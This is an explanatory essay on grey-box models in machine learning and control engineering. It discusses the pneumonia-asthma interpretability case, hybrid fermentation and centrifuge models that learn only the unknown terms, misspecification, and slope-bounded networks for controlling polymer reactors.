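# Grey-box models and safety: when built-in structure is worth its cost in capability

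## What grey-box models are and how their cost can be counted

A grey-box model is one in which people fix part of the form in advance, from physical law or other knowledge they can read, and fit the rest to data. Control engineers have used the name since the early 1990s, at first for industrial plants, and the idea now appears in weather forecasting, chemistry, vehicles and language models. The fixed part may make the model easier to check, and steadier in conditions that the data did not cover. But the model usually loses some accuracy or range, or takes engineers more time to build. A hospital study from the 1990s is a good example of this trade-off, partly because the loss people usually quote from it is too high.

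### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a group of US researchers tested in the mid-1990s whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. The plan was to predict each patient's risk of death and admit only those at high risk. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset the best network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each medical finding a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

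A rule learner, a program that writes its model as a list of if-then rules, changed their minds. On one of the project's datasets it had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana says that the rule turned up one night and the team took it to the doctors at the next project meeting. After some thought, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern. They regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner.

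The pattern was real, but it was wrong to act on because the low death rate depended on patients being admitted, which was what the model was supposed to decide. Caruana (2022) argues in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, who wants to forecast deaths under existing care, but needs repair before it guides treatment.

No accuracy score could have revealed this problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that counted asthma as protective scored better for doing so. The trouble would have begun when hospitals used the model to send asthmatics home, where they would no longer have received intensive care. A difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used is called distribution shift, and here using the model would have caused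 it. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, had acknowledged the underlying weakness. Their 14,199 records covered only hospital inpatients, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would test this assumption cleanly, but they ruled that out as unethical.

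The neural networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and the team knew ways to fix it, such as dropping the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatics. But they could not fix patterns nobody had found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive care and so look safer than they are. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which anyone who noticed it could set to zero or make positive.

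The well-known gap of 0.09 in AUC overstates how much accuracy the project had to give up for a readable model. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) compares eleven models trained on 1,601 patients and tested on 686 others. "Dire outcomes" included deaths, severe complications and some intensive-care admissions. The best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.829 with only 800 training patients, and the decline may have come from the way the team selected its variables. The rule learner, a readable model with 35 rules over 22 variables, scored 0.851, which was about 0.01 below the network and not a significant difference.

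On the larger dataset of 14,199 inpatients, the network outperformed logistic regression by only about 0.02. Caruana and his co-authors found the dangerous asthma pattern again in this dataset in 2015, so the pattern and the large performance gap may come from different patients.

Their 2015 model was an additive one. It predicts the log-odds of death as a sum of separate curves:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

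Each *f*ⱼ is a curve of any shape for one variable, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables, which a doctor can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 surfaces. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, a much less readable method. It therefore recovered most of the lead the neural network had held.

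It also relearned the asthma pattern, and it showed the same suspicious dip for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The heart-rate curve looked odd because the database stored every normal value as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. An expert can delete or redraw any of these curves. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the remaining predictions.

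### White, grey and black

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box come from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of dynamic systems from measured inputs and outputs. A white-box model takes its form and parameters from known laws, with nothing fitted beyond calibration. A black-box model's form uses no knowledge of the particular system, and all its parameters come from data. In *Grey Box Modelling*, Sohlberg and Jacobsen (2008) credit the control engineer Torsten Bohlin with describing the grey zone between the two in 1991, where part of the model comes from knowledge of the system and part from data. They sum up the idea as "don't estimate what you already know but test your knowledge against experimental data".

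In *Approaches to Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, Ljung sorts models into shades of grey by how much the engineer knows about the system. Off-white models are full physical equations with a few unknown constants. For smoke-grey models, the engineer uses a little physics to transform the measurements so that a simple linear model fits them. Ljung's rule is to use only high-school physics and spend no more than ten minutes on this. For steel-grey models, the engineer knows only which variables should determine the switching between several local models, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude. Slate-grey models either infer the switching from data as well or combine simple standard blocks. Black models are flexible functions such as neural networks.

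Anything about a model's form that people fix before training is a structural prior. They have several ways of building one in:

- Balance equations state that mass, energy or some other quantity is neither created nor lost. Sohlberg and Jacobsen describe a steel works where strip runs through four tanks of acid to remove oxide. Mass balances fix how the liquids flow and mix, and only the rate at which the oxide uses up acid comes from data. The learned part can sit inside the equations, as it does here, or run beside them and correct their output.
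- Signs and bounds limit how the output may respond. The change in output per unit change in an input is called the gain, and its sign says which way to turn the valve. For a 12-kilometre stretch of river between two power stations, engineers fitted a linear model of the water levels and restricted its steady-state gain and its response times to physically sensible values. In simulation, control based on the model gave about 5% more electricity from the same water.
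- Symmetries say which changes to the input must leave the answer alone. Turning a molecule round in empty space does not change its energy.
- Modules divide the work among parts with defined jobs, such as one that locates obstacles and another that plans a path. The opposite is an end-to-end model, one trained network that maps raw inputs to final outputs with no hand-defined stages between them.
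- Readable intermediate variables force the model to compute quantities with names, such as the distance to the car in front, on the way to its answer.

A prior can be a hard or a soft constraint. A hard constraint is a property that the model's form guarantees for every input. A soft constraint is a property that training encourages, usually through a penalty for breaking it, but the trained model may still break it.

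The obvious danger is that the fixed part is wrong. This is called misspecification, and more data cannot correct it. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, distinguish it from random error, which shrinks as data accumulate. In their example, the system's true output is arctan(*u*), but the model is restricted to a straight line, *y* = *au*. The best value of *a* then depends on which inputs are in the data. Near zero the arctangent has a slope of almost 1, so a line fitted to small inputs predicts an output of about 4 when *u* is 4, while the true value is about 1.3. A model with the wrong structure can thus fit the training data very well but do badly at extrapolation, which is prediction outside the range of those data. Schoukens and Ljung advise designing the experiment to cover the intended use, which the hospital researchers could not do for ethical reasons.

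Machine-learning readers may find these definitions odd, since they concern where the knowledge came from and leave open whether anyone can follow the result. *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* (Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, 2025) traces how "white" and "black" have drifted towards meaning "understandable" and "opaque", and observes that the two senses can classify the same model differently. A large physical simulation can consist entirely of known laws and still be too complicated for anyone to follow, while a small decision tree learned entirely from data is easy to read. The additive pneumonia model is a borderline case. Additivity is a structural prior, but it contains nothing about pneumonia, so by the older definition the model is a black box, even though people can read it. It becomes a grey box when a doctor redraws the asthma curve. The older definitions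 are more useful for counting costs because they separate what engineers built in from what they got for it.

### Readable, checkable, reliable

People often use "safety" or "trustworthiness" for everything they hope to gain from grey-box models, but these terms cover at least three distinct properties. Transparency means that a person can follow how the model reaches its output. Verifiability is how far someone can prove a stated property of the model or check it exhaustively, rather than sampling it with tests. Robustness means that the model keeps working under distribution shift.

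The logistic regression of the 1990s was transparent but, before its repair, not robust. Anyone could see its negative weight on asthma, but this did not help patients until somebody changed the weight. Verifiability would not have helped by itself either. A proof could have established that the model lowers its risk estimate whenever a patient has asthma, but doctors would still have had to judge whether that property was desirable.

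A model can also be verifiable without being transparent. Engineers can build a neural network whose output never falls when a chosen input rises, for instance by forbidding negative weights along the relevant paths. The guarantee holds for every input, even though the network may have thousands of weights that mean nothing to a reader. A large network trained on very varied data may also perform well in new conditions, even if nobody can read it or prove anything useful about it. The only evidence for this kind of robustness is that the model has worked so far.

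Additive models also become harder to inspect as they grow. When Caruana and colleagues applied their additive method to hospital readmissions, the model had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could still look at the curve for any one term, but no doctor will look at all of them, so the researchers sorted the terms by their effect on each patient and displayed the top six for three patients. This explains individual predictions, but it protects less well against the problem that had worried the pneumonia team, an unknown bad pattern somewhere in the model, because a harmful term may never rank near the top for any patient.

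Reading one model can help people verify another by showing them which properties to test. People must state a property before they can verify it, and probably no one in 1995 would have thought to write down "asthma must not lower the risk score". They found that requirement by reading the rule learner's rules. They can then easily check the neural network for the same fault by changing the asthma entry for a set of patients and seeing which way the prediction moves. The project's researchers did more or less this, but they had no reason to think their list of properties was complete.

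### Must accuracy suffer?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the common assumption that readable models are less accurate. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, once the data has been sensibly prepared. Such data comes in tables where each column stands for something, such as age or number of previous arrests. In a leading example from criminal justice, a list of three rules using age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use.

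Rudin argues that this is to be expected when a dataset is noisy and limited, because many quite different models then fit it almost equally well, and a large enough collection of good models is likely to include a readable one. The pneumonia data fit that description. When Cooper's team compared eight methods on them in 1997, from logistic regression to neural networks, the error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. The team calculated that telling the methods apart would typically require hundreds of thousands of patients. Rudin also argues that readable models improve accuracy over the life of a project, because people who can see what a model does find mistakes in their data. The heart-rate curve with its missing middle is an example.

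Rudin states some of the argument's limits. Building a readable model can take more computation and expert time than training a black box. The evidence for simple models is also much weaker for images, sound and free text, where a single pixel or sound sample means nothing on its own. Rudin cites image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples as a sign that readable designs can work on such data too. This research result is promising, but it is not a pattern seen across many datasets. Most of the systems that people now call AI work on images, sound or free text.

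A model that predicts "about as well" as another may still lead to much higher spending or more harm. The 2005 pneumonia paper, which Caruana co-wrote, draws a lesson nearly opposite to that of the 2015 paper. It urges researchers to seek the highest possible predictive performance, because small gains matter in a common disease. It estimates that each percentage point cut from admissions of pneumonia patients seen in US emergency departments would save about $89 million a year, in 1994 dollars. This is a good reason not to dismiss a small difference in AUC. But the estimate assumes, as before, that patients would have fared equally well at home. Of the 394 test patients whom the network would have sent home, 132 had been treated in hospital. If asthmatics were among them, the savings would have come partly from withdrawing the care that kept them alive.

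### A simple account of the trade

Building structure into a model can reduce its accuracy in ordinary conditions, narrow its range of tasks, slow it down, or add engineering time. Together these make up the structure's capability cost. A small formula illustrates, with invented numbers, how this cost compares with the benefit when a structured model is used many times in place of an unstructured one.

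Let *p* be the share of uses that fall outside the training conditions, and *b* the average loss that the structure avoids in each of them. Let *c* be the extra loss that the structure causes in each ordinary use. Let *v* be the value of being able to check the model, and *e* the cost of the extra engineering, both spread over the number of uses. Structure pays when

*pb* + *v* > (1 − *p*)*c* + *e*

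Solving for *p* gives the break-even share:

*p* = (*c* + *e* − *v*) / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose that a failure in unfamiliar conditions is fifty times as bad as the everyday loss of accuracy, so that *b* = 50 and *c* = 1, and set *v* and *e* to zero. The break-even share is then 1/51, or about 2%. A designer who expects more than one use in fifty to be unfamiliar should accept the structure, even though it makes the model slightly worse the other 98% of the time. If failures are milder and *b* is only 5, the share rises to 1/6, or about 17%. With *b* back at 50, an engineering cost of *e* = 0.5 per use raises the share from 2% to about 3%. The engineering cost per use is high for a plant with a single controller, but negligible for a model that runs a billion times.

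Rudin in effect claims that *c* is close to zero for tabular data, which leaves only the engineering cost to weigh against the structure. The decision in the pneumonia project depended mostly on *v*. Its members would not put a model into a clinical trial unless they could inspect it, so a network they could not inspect would have saved no patients, however high its AUC.

Some of these terms are easier to measure than others. Designers can get *c* from an ordinary test set, once they have converted AUC into deaths or dollars, and *e* from a project's accounts. But *p* and *b* concern conditions that the data do not contain, so designers mostly have to guess them or wait for examples to occur. A habit of comparing models on test sets can therefore lead people to undervalue structure. People can also overvalue it by assuming that *b* is positive. If the fixed part is misspecified in the conditions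 where designers were relying on it, *b* is negative, the structure adds to the loss in unfamiliar cases, and only a large enough *v* can still justify it.

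## Fermentation: learning only the unknown part of the equations

In a fed-batch fermentation, cells grow in a tank while an operator gradually adds sugar and other nutrients. Drug makers produce penicillin and therapeutic proteins this way. Part of the process is easy to write as equations, because any sugar that enters the tank must either stay there or feed the cells. The cells' growth rate is much harder to describe, because it depends on biochemistry that nobody can model in full. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, kept the easy equations and trained a neural network to supply the growth rate.

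### The reactor model

Let *X* be the concentration of cells, *S* the concentration of sugar and *V* the volume of liquid. A pump adds liquid at rate *F*, with sugar at concentration *S*ᵢₙ. If the cells grow at a rate μ per unit of cells, the total mass of cells changes only through growth:

d(*XV*)/d*t* = μ*XV*

The volume rises at rate *F*, so the product rule turns this into an equation for the concentration of cells. The same bookkeeping for sugar gives a second equation:

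d*X*/d*t* = μ*X* − (*F*/*V*)*X*

d*S*/d*t* = −*k*₁μ*X* + (*F*/*V*)(*S*ᵢₙ − *S*)

d*V*/d*t* = *F*

Here *k*₁ is the amount of sugar that goes into each unit of new cells. The terms with μ describe growth, and the terms with *F*/*V* describe how the incoming liquid changes the concentrations. Engineers know or can measure everything except μ, so the network estimates μ from the state of the tank.

Tipireddy, Perdikaris and colleagues (2019), in *A comparative study of physics-informed neural network models for learning unknown dynamics*, simulate this reactor with a growth law taken from the 1992 paper:

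μ = μ\**S* / (*K*ₘ + *S* + *S*²/*K*ᵢ)

With their constants (μ\* = 5, *K*ₘ = 10, *K*ᵢ = 0.1), growth is slow when sugar is scarce, peaks at *S* = 1 and slows again above that because excess sugar inhibits the cells. Their first run starts at this peak, where μ is about 0.24. The hybrid model's network has to recover the curve from records of *X*, *S* and *V*, without being given the formula.

Nobody measures μ directly, so the network can't be trained on known values of it. Instead, the equations use the network's current estimate of μ to predict how much *X*, *S* and *V* should change between one measurement and the next, and training adjusts the network's weights to bring this prediction closer to the measured change.

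The equations impose one hard constraint, which holds however badly the training goes. The quantity *V*(*S* + *k*₁*X*) counts the sugar in the tank plus the sugar that has already become cells. Its rate of change is exactly *FS*ᵢₙ for any value of μ, because the growth terms cancel. A poor network can therefore predict the wrong growth, but it cannot create or destroy sugar.

It is also narrow. If the network outputs a positive growth rate when no sugar is left, the model's cells keep consuming sugar and *S* becomes negative. *A Simultaneous Approach for Training Neural Differential-Algebraic Systems of Equations* (2025), which uses a similar reactor, keeps variables above a lower bound by adjusting the trained network's output when necessary. *Hybrid modeling framework for bioprocesses with minimal prior knowledge and limited data* starts from such requirements and fixes little else, because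 it is meant for early development, when only a few batches exist. The balances also don't determine whether extra sugar speeds or slows growth, and a controller needs the sign of that effect.

Psichogios and Ungar found that their hybrid model interpolated and extrapolated much more accurately than a standard black-box network and needed significantly fewer training examples. When nobody had a formula for the growth rate, the hybrid also estimated that rate better than two conventional methods, including the extended Kalman filter, which updates its estimate as measurements arrive. The network learns how the growth rate depends on the state of the tank, so engineers can also use it to predict a run and choose a feeding plan.

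Tipireddy and colleagues used simulated data without noise to compare a hybrid model, which learned only μ, with a black-box model, which learned all three equations. After one training run, the black-box model followed the cells and the volume well from a new starting point but drifted slightly on sugar, while the hybrid matched all three. The difference between the models was much larger with a second training method, which fits a smooth curve to the measurements while learning the rates. The black-box model's errors built up quickly, but the hybrid, trained on 25 seconds of one run, could follow a different run for 50 seconds. Some of the black-box model's disadvantage therefore came from how it was trained.

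### Four experiments instead of eight

Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, use a small example to show why a known equation saves data. A response *y* depends on three factors, which act separately and in combination but without any curvature. A formula for this has eight coefficients, so experimenters need 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs, one for each combination of low and high settings. Now suppose they know how the third factor acts:

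*y* = *x*₃/(*x*₃ + *p*) · *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂)

Only *f* remains to be learned. It has four coefficients, so four runs are enough. The experimenters can also predict the response at values of *x*₃ they have never tried. If *p* = 2 and a run at *x*₃ = 2 gave *y* = 3, the known fraction was 1/2, so *f* was 6. At *x*₃ = 18, with *x*₁ and *x*₂ unchanged, the fraction is 0.9 and *y* should be 5.4. They cannot extrapolate like this in *x*₁ and *x*₂, because *f* is reliable only in the range where they have data.

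Four runs are enough only if the experimenters also know *p*. If they run all four at the same *x*₃, every value of *p* fits equally well once they rescale *f*, so the accuracy of their extrapolation depends on how well they guessed *p*. A fifth run at a second value of *x*₃ would let them determine *p*.

The known equation can also come before the network. If it combines *x*₁ and *x*₂ into a single quantity *g*, and the network learns from *g* and *x*₃, training again takes fewer experiments. But this model extrapolates differently, because experimenters can take *x*₁ outside its tested range as long as they change *x*₂ to keep *g* within its own tested range.

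The savings can be large. Schweidtmann and colleagues put the cost of one 250-millilitre culture of mammalian cells at several hundred dollars. With ten factors, one known relation would cut the full set of runs from 1,024 to 512. Industry, however, seems to have been slow to adopt hybrids. Schweidtmann and colleagues count over 150 scientific publications in more than 20 years but only "some recent industrial applications". The fermentation researcher Krist Gernaey still expects the growing number of case studies to lead to pilot studies, according to *How hybrid models could accelerate process scaleup*, an article in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN.

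### Inside the equations or beside them

The 1992 reactor model is a serial hybrid, in which the network supplies a missing quantity that the equations need in order to run. In a parallel hybrid, the equations produce a complete prediction on their own and the network adds a correction. Engineers can therefore leave an existing simulator unchanged and train a network on its errors. But the corrected output may violate the equations, and the correction can be almost anything outside the training data.

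Van Can, Hellinga and colleagues (1996), in *Strategy for dynamic process modeling based on neural networks in macroscopic balances*, tested both forms on a real pressure vessel. The serial model was accurate after a limited number of experiments and extrapolated reliably. The parallel model extrapolated poorly, and a pure black box needed much more data. They explain that experiments for a serial model need to cover only the inputs and outputs of the poorly known terms. In the fermentation tank, for example, a network that has learned how growth depends on sugar should still work if the operator changes the feed rate or starts with more liquid, because the balance equations account for those changes. But the balances don't help the network predict growth at sugar levels missing from its training data.

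In *Understanding and applying the extrapolation properties of serial gray-box models* (1998), Van Can, Te Braake and colleagues applied the serial form to an enzyme reaction that converts penicillin G, using real data. The balances were known, and the network learned the effect of acidity. They compared this model with one that used more knowledge and one that relied more on data, and recommended the serial form mainly for calculating the best operating conditions for a process.

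Parallel models can extrapolate well. Thompson and Kramer (1994), in *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, combined a simple model of penicillin fermentation with a network that corrected it, then made the result satisfy the mass balances. In regions without data, the simple model determined the prediction. This requires the correction to shrink toward zero far from the training data, which an ordinary network's output does not do by itself. Their hybrid needed less data than a pure network and extrapolated more reliably.

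A recent experiment in Karlsruhe, Germany, gives the clearest comparison of the two forms. *Enhancing decanter centrifuge process design with data-driven material parameters in multi-compartment modeling* (Zhai, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) models a laboratory centrifuge that spins solid particles out of water. Its equations divide the machine into compartments and track the mass in each. In the serial version, a network supplies two quantities that nobody can measure directly: a correction to the particles' settling speed and the extra packing of the sediment caused by shearing.

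With 238 measurements covering the whole operating range, the black-box, parallel and serial models had similar errors. The researchers then trained them on 101 measurements from a narrow band of spinning speeds and tested them on the rest. The black box predicted negative amounts of solids in the outgoing water, and for one material it wrongly predicted that slower spinning would give cleaner water. The parallel model did better, but at high speeds it wrongly predicted that faster spinning would leave more solids in the water. The serial model's error on the water stayed close to its error with the full data, and at very low speeds its predictions correctly approached the amount of solids in the incoming water.

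The three models differed less in their predictions for the sediment, where the true relationship is nearly linear over much of the range. All three failed on a few measurements at the lowest speeds, which have little practical use.

### When the fixed part is wrong

The relation *x*₃/(*x*₃ + *p*) in the three-factor example is also a common way to describe growth that levels off as sugar increases. An engineer who did not know about sugar inhibition might put it into the reactor model as μ = μ\**S*/(*K*ₘ + *S*). With Tipireddy and colleagues' constants, this equation gives a rate only 1% too high at *S* = 0.1. At *S* = 3.5, the concentration of the feed, it gives 1.30 when the true rate is 0.13. Runs with scarce sugar would not reveal this tenfold error, however many there were, and the engineer would be most confident in the equation that was meant to make extrapolation safe.

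Even a correct equation can make predictions worse. In *Cell culture process dynamics and metabolic flux distributions using hybrid models*, Kailasanathan, Sivaram and Mansouri (2025) developed five models of hamster-cell cultures, each with more built-in knowledge than the one before. They had data from 33 cultures and kept five for testing.

| What the researchers fixed | What the network learned | Test error (thousandths) |
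|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The next day's values | about 6.4 |
| Values change by adding up rates | Total rates of change | 5.5 |
| Inflow and outflow | Rates of production and consumption | 5.0 |
| Rates proportional to living cells | Rates per cell | 2.5 |
| A separate term for cell death | Rates per cell, with growth and death apart | 3.5 |

The mass balance, which people usually consider the main attraction of a hybrid, reduced the error by only about a tenth. The assumption that twice as many cells consume twice as much halved the error. Adding cell death then made the model worse, even though cells do die. This is probably because the number of living cells in these equations depends only on the difference between growth and death, so the network had to find both values when the living-cell data determined only their difference. With five test cultures, some of the increase in error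 may also be due to chance.

*Hybrid Models Based on Machine Learning and an Increasing Degree of Process Knowledge* (Narayanan, Luna and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in cell cultures. GEN reports that when test conditions resembled the training conditions, the data-driven model needed 50 training runs and the best hybrids needed 30. Hybrids with separate growth and death rates, or with formulas for the reaction rates, also needed 50. A fully mechanistic model needed 10 but had a larger error. In new conditions, the data-driven model was still inadequate after 50 runs, and one of the hybrids did best.

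The known equations may also contradict each other. *Data-driven and physics informed modeling of Chinese Hamster Ovary cell bioreactors* (Cui, Bertalan and colleagues, 2024) uses a cell-culture model with 35 unknown reaction rates. The 14 rates for reactions inside the cell have published formulas, and 24 balances require that certain substances do not accumulate. This gives 38 independent equations for 35 unknowns, so they generally cannot all hold. A modeller can enforce the formulas exactly and the balances approximately, or the other way round. The two choices generally predict substantially different courses for the same culture, so building in the physics here requires the modeller to judge which equations to trust.

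### When the learned part takes over

A flexible network can also push the equations aside. Suppose a culture grows at 0.24*X*, and an engineer models it as

d*X*/d*t* = θ*X* + *network*(*X*)

where θ is meant to be the growth rate. The model fits perfectly with θ = 0.24 and a network that puts out zero. It fits just as well with θ = 5 and a network that puts out −4.76*X*. Both versions make the same predictions on the data, but in the second one θ has lost its meaning, and outside the data the model depends on a large correction that no equation controls.

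The 1992 reactor is less exposed to this. The same μ appears in the balances for cells and for sugar, so the cell measurements determine μ and the sugar measurements then determine *k*₁. The centrifuge is more doubtful. Its settling correction was meant to correct errors in how the model describes particles sinking through a crowded liquid. But the required correction grew with the flow through the machine, and Zhai and colleagues suspect that it also compensates for their simplified description of the water flow. This does not harm the predictions in their tests, but it would mislead anyone who reads the correction as a property of the particles.

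Researchers who combine physical equations with large neural networks have tried to prevent such takeovers during training. One simple method penalises large corrections, which in the example above would favour θ = 0.24. But the smallest correction is not always the right one. If the cells grow at 0.24 and die at 0.04, and the engineer has left death out of the equation, the penalty favours θ = 0.20 with no correction, so the model fits well but its growth rate is wrong.

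In *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching*, Sangra Singh, Lavda and colleagues (2026) use one hidden variable for the physical parameters and another for variation that the physics does not explain. In one example, an electrical circuit, the equations cover the capacitor and the inductor, and a network has to learn the effect of the resistance. The model infers a range of likely values for the physical parameters from a short stretch of observed behaviour. Training rewards accurate predictions but penalises parameter values that stray from a prior, a distribution of physically plausible values set before looking at the data. A prior centred near 0.24 would heavily penalise θ = 5, but it could also pull the estimate away from 0.20.

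On simulated systems and real weather data, the method did at least as well as purely data-driven models and earlier grey-box models. But the prior is a soft constraint, so enough data can override it. A badly chosen prior will also pull the parameters towards wrong values.

### What more data changes

In the centrifuge study, the equations helped only when the researchers removed data. Bradley, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *From Grey-Box to Green-Box*, examined this effect more widely with models that monitor bridges and aircraft. They chose cases where they had already seen physics help, so their results probably overstate the usual benefit.

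One case was the Tamar Bridge in south-west England, whose deck shifts as its cables expand and contract with temperature. The researchers fitted a straight line to the first 500 readings and trained a second model to correct it, which makes this a parallel hybrid. The record runs from September to January, so a model trained on the early part has to extrapolate to colder weather. On their error scale, always predicting the average scores 100. With a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar past readings, the hybrid got its error below 30 using 10% of the record, while the black box needed 30%. But to get the error below 10, the hybrid needed 70% of the record and the black box still needed only 30%.

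The black box did better when both models had between 40% and 60% of the record. The straight line did not fully describe how the deck moves with temperature, and subtracting it may have left a more complicated pattern to learn. This mild misspecification left the line good enough for a rough forecast from little data but made a precise one harder. When the researchers used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, the hybrid reached every target with less data.

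Using physics to convert raw sensor readings into forces and pressures before training made the neural network slightly less accurate at predicting strain on an aircraft wing. Some of the raw readings already had a nearly linear relationship with strain.

The advantage did persist in a study of how wind shakes the Tamar Bridge. The training data contained only winds below 30 miles per hour, but the test included stronger ones. The grey-box model had a built-in term for the lift that strong winds from the north or south produce. It beat the black box at every amount of training data from 100 to 1,000 points, and the gap did not close, because none of the extra points came from strong winds. The grey-box model had eleven settings to tune, compared with the black box's three, and took longer to train. In the earlier break-even formula, only data from new conditions reduce *p*, the share of uses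 that fall outside the training range.

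## Polymer plants: guaranteeing which way the valve should move

The mass balances in a fermentation model do not show whether more sugar will speed growth or slow it. Plastics makers that used neural networks to control their reactors in the late 1990s faced the same difficulty. A polyethylene reactor makes many grades of plastic in turn, and the effect of an adjustment can differ tenfold between grades, so a straight-line model fitted to one grade controls the others badly. A neural network can fit all the grades, but under some conditions it may predict that a valve has no effect, or the opposite of its real effect. The software company AspenTech designed a network that cannot make these errors, while its competitor Pavilion Technologies put limits around an ordinary network.

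### How a controller uses its model

The standard way to supervise such a plant is model predictive control. Every few minutes, a computer uses a model of the plant to predict the outputs over the coming hours for different sequences of valve movements. It picks the sequence that brings the outputs closest to their targets without large movements, while keeping every valve within set limits on position and speed. It then makes only the first movement, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. In *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, Piche, Keeler and colleagues put the number of industrial applications at over 2,000, nearly all with linear models.

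The computer needs both the model's prediction of the output at the current settings and the gain, which is the slope of the model's curve. A model can pass close to every recorded point and still have the wrong slope at many of them.

A simple controller divides the change it needs by the gain. If the gain is 0.5 and the output must rise by 2, the input must rise by 4. This goes wrong when the gain is close to zero. Ordinary neural networks are often built from S-shaped curves such as *y* = tanh(*x*), which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope is 1 − tanh²(*x*), which is about 0.01 at *x* = 3, so the controller multiplies every required change by about 100. To lower *y* by 0.1, it would move *x* by about 10, although a move of 1.6 would be enough on this curve. The flat stretch may also exist only in the network. If the plant's real gain there is 0.5, the output will fall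 by 5 instead of 0.1.

Model predictive control usually penalises large movements, which turns this fault into a different one. For a single step with gain *g* and required change *d*, the best movement *m* minimises (*gm* − *d*)² + *m*², which gives

*m* = *gd* / (*g*² + 1)

With *g* = 0.01 and *d* = −0.1, the controller moves the valve by only −0.001, because in its model the valve has almost no effect.

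The penalty does not protect against a gain of the wrong sign, which engineers call gain inversion, because *m* always takes the sign of *gd*. Suppose the real gain is 1, the model's gain is −1 and the output must rise by 1. A controller that divides by the gain lowers the input by 1, and the output falls to 2 below its target. The controller then lowers the input by 2, and the output falls to 4 below. The shortfall doubles at every step until the valve reaches its limit. Shifting the model's predictions up or down to match each new measurement doesn't help, because the slope still has the wrong sign.

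### Ten reasons to keep networks out of plants

*The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (Turner and Guiver, 2003) gives ten reasons why neural networks should never directly control a manufacturing plant. Both authors worked for AspenTech, and the paper also introduces the company's alternative.

Four of the reasons concern the gain. In addition to flat stretches and inversion, there is the problem, which Turner and Guiver point out, that training rewards accurate predictions regardless of the slopes. They show the slope of one network trained on industrial data. It peaks and dips where the data happened to be dense or sparse, and reaches zero in one place. They argue that no sensible engineer would believe the process behaves this way.

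They also describe a fault that appears only with several valves. Suppose two valves affect two outputs, and the model's gains are 1 and 1 for the first output and 1 and 1.01 for the second. To raise the first output by 1 and leave the second alone, the controller must move one valve by 101 and the other by −100, because the two valves have nearly the same effect in the model. Checking the size of each gain would not catch this fault, because each gain looks reasonable.

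Three more reasons concern data. Plant records cover only some combinations of settings, partly because operators tend to change several things together. To evaluate moving one valve while everything else stays fixed, a controller often needs a prediction for a combination that never occurred. The company can run special tests to fill some of these gaps, but the tests are expensive and never cover everything. Engineers also have to retrain the network whenever the plant changes.

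The remaining three are closer to ridicule. Engineers who install neural networks surround them with limits, or switch to another model when the plant leaves familiar conditions. Turner and Guiver ask why anyone accepts this in software when they would laugh at a valve that stuck at random and sometimes worked backwards. This is the weakest part of their case, because chemical plants also have alarms and automatic shut-offs around conventional equipment, and needing such protection doesn't show that a controller is useless.

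### A network with limits on its slope

Turner and Guiver's alternative, the bounded derivative network, starts from the slope. They take an ordinary network of tanh curves to represent the slope and integrate it to get the model. The integral of tanh(*x*) is log(cosh *x*), which looks like a V with a rounded bottom. Their example adds a straight line to it:

*y* = log(cosh *x*) + 1.1*x*

d*y*/d*x* = tanh(*x*) + 1.1

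Since tanh(*x*) lies between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.1 and 2.1. The model therefore never reverses the valve's predicted effect, and a controller that divides by the gain never multiplies a required change by more than 10. Far from zero, the curve is nearly straight, with a slope close to 2.1 on the right and 0.1 on the left, so the model at least extrapolates without sudden swings.

The full network adds up many such curves. In simplified notation,

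*y* = *a*₀ + Σₖ *a*ₖ*x*ₖ + Σⱼ *c*ⱼ log(cosh *z*ⱼ)

where each *z*ⱼ is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weight *v*ⱼₖ on input *x*ₖ, plus a constant. The slope for input *x*ₖ is

∂*y*/∂*x*ₖ = *a*ₖ + Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*v*ⱼₖ tanh(*z*ⱼ)

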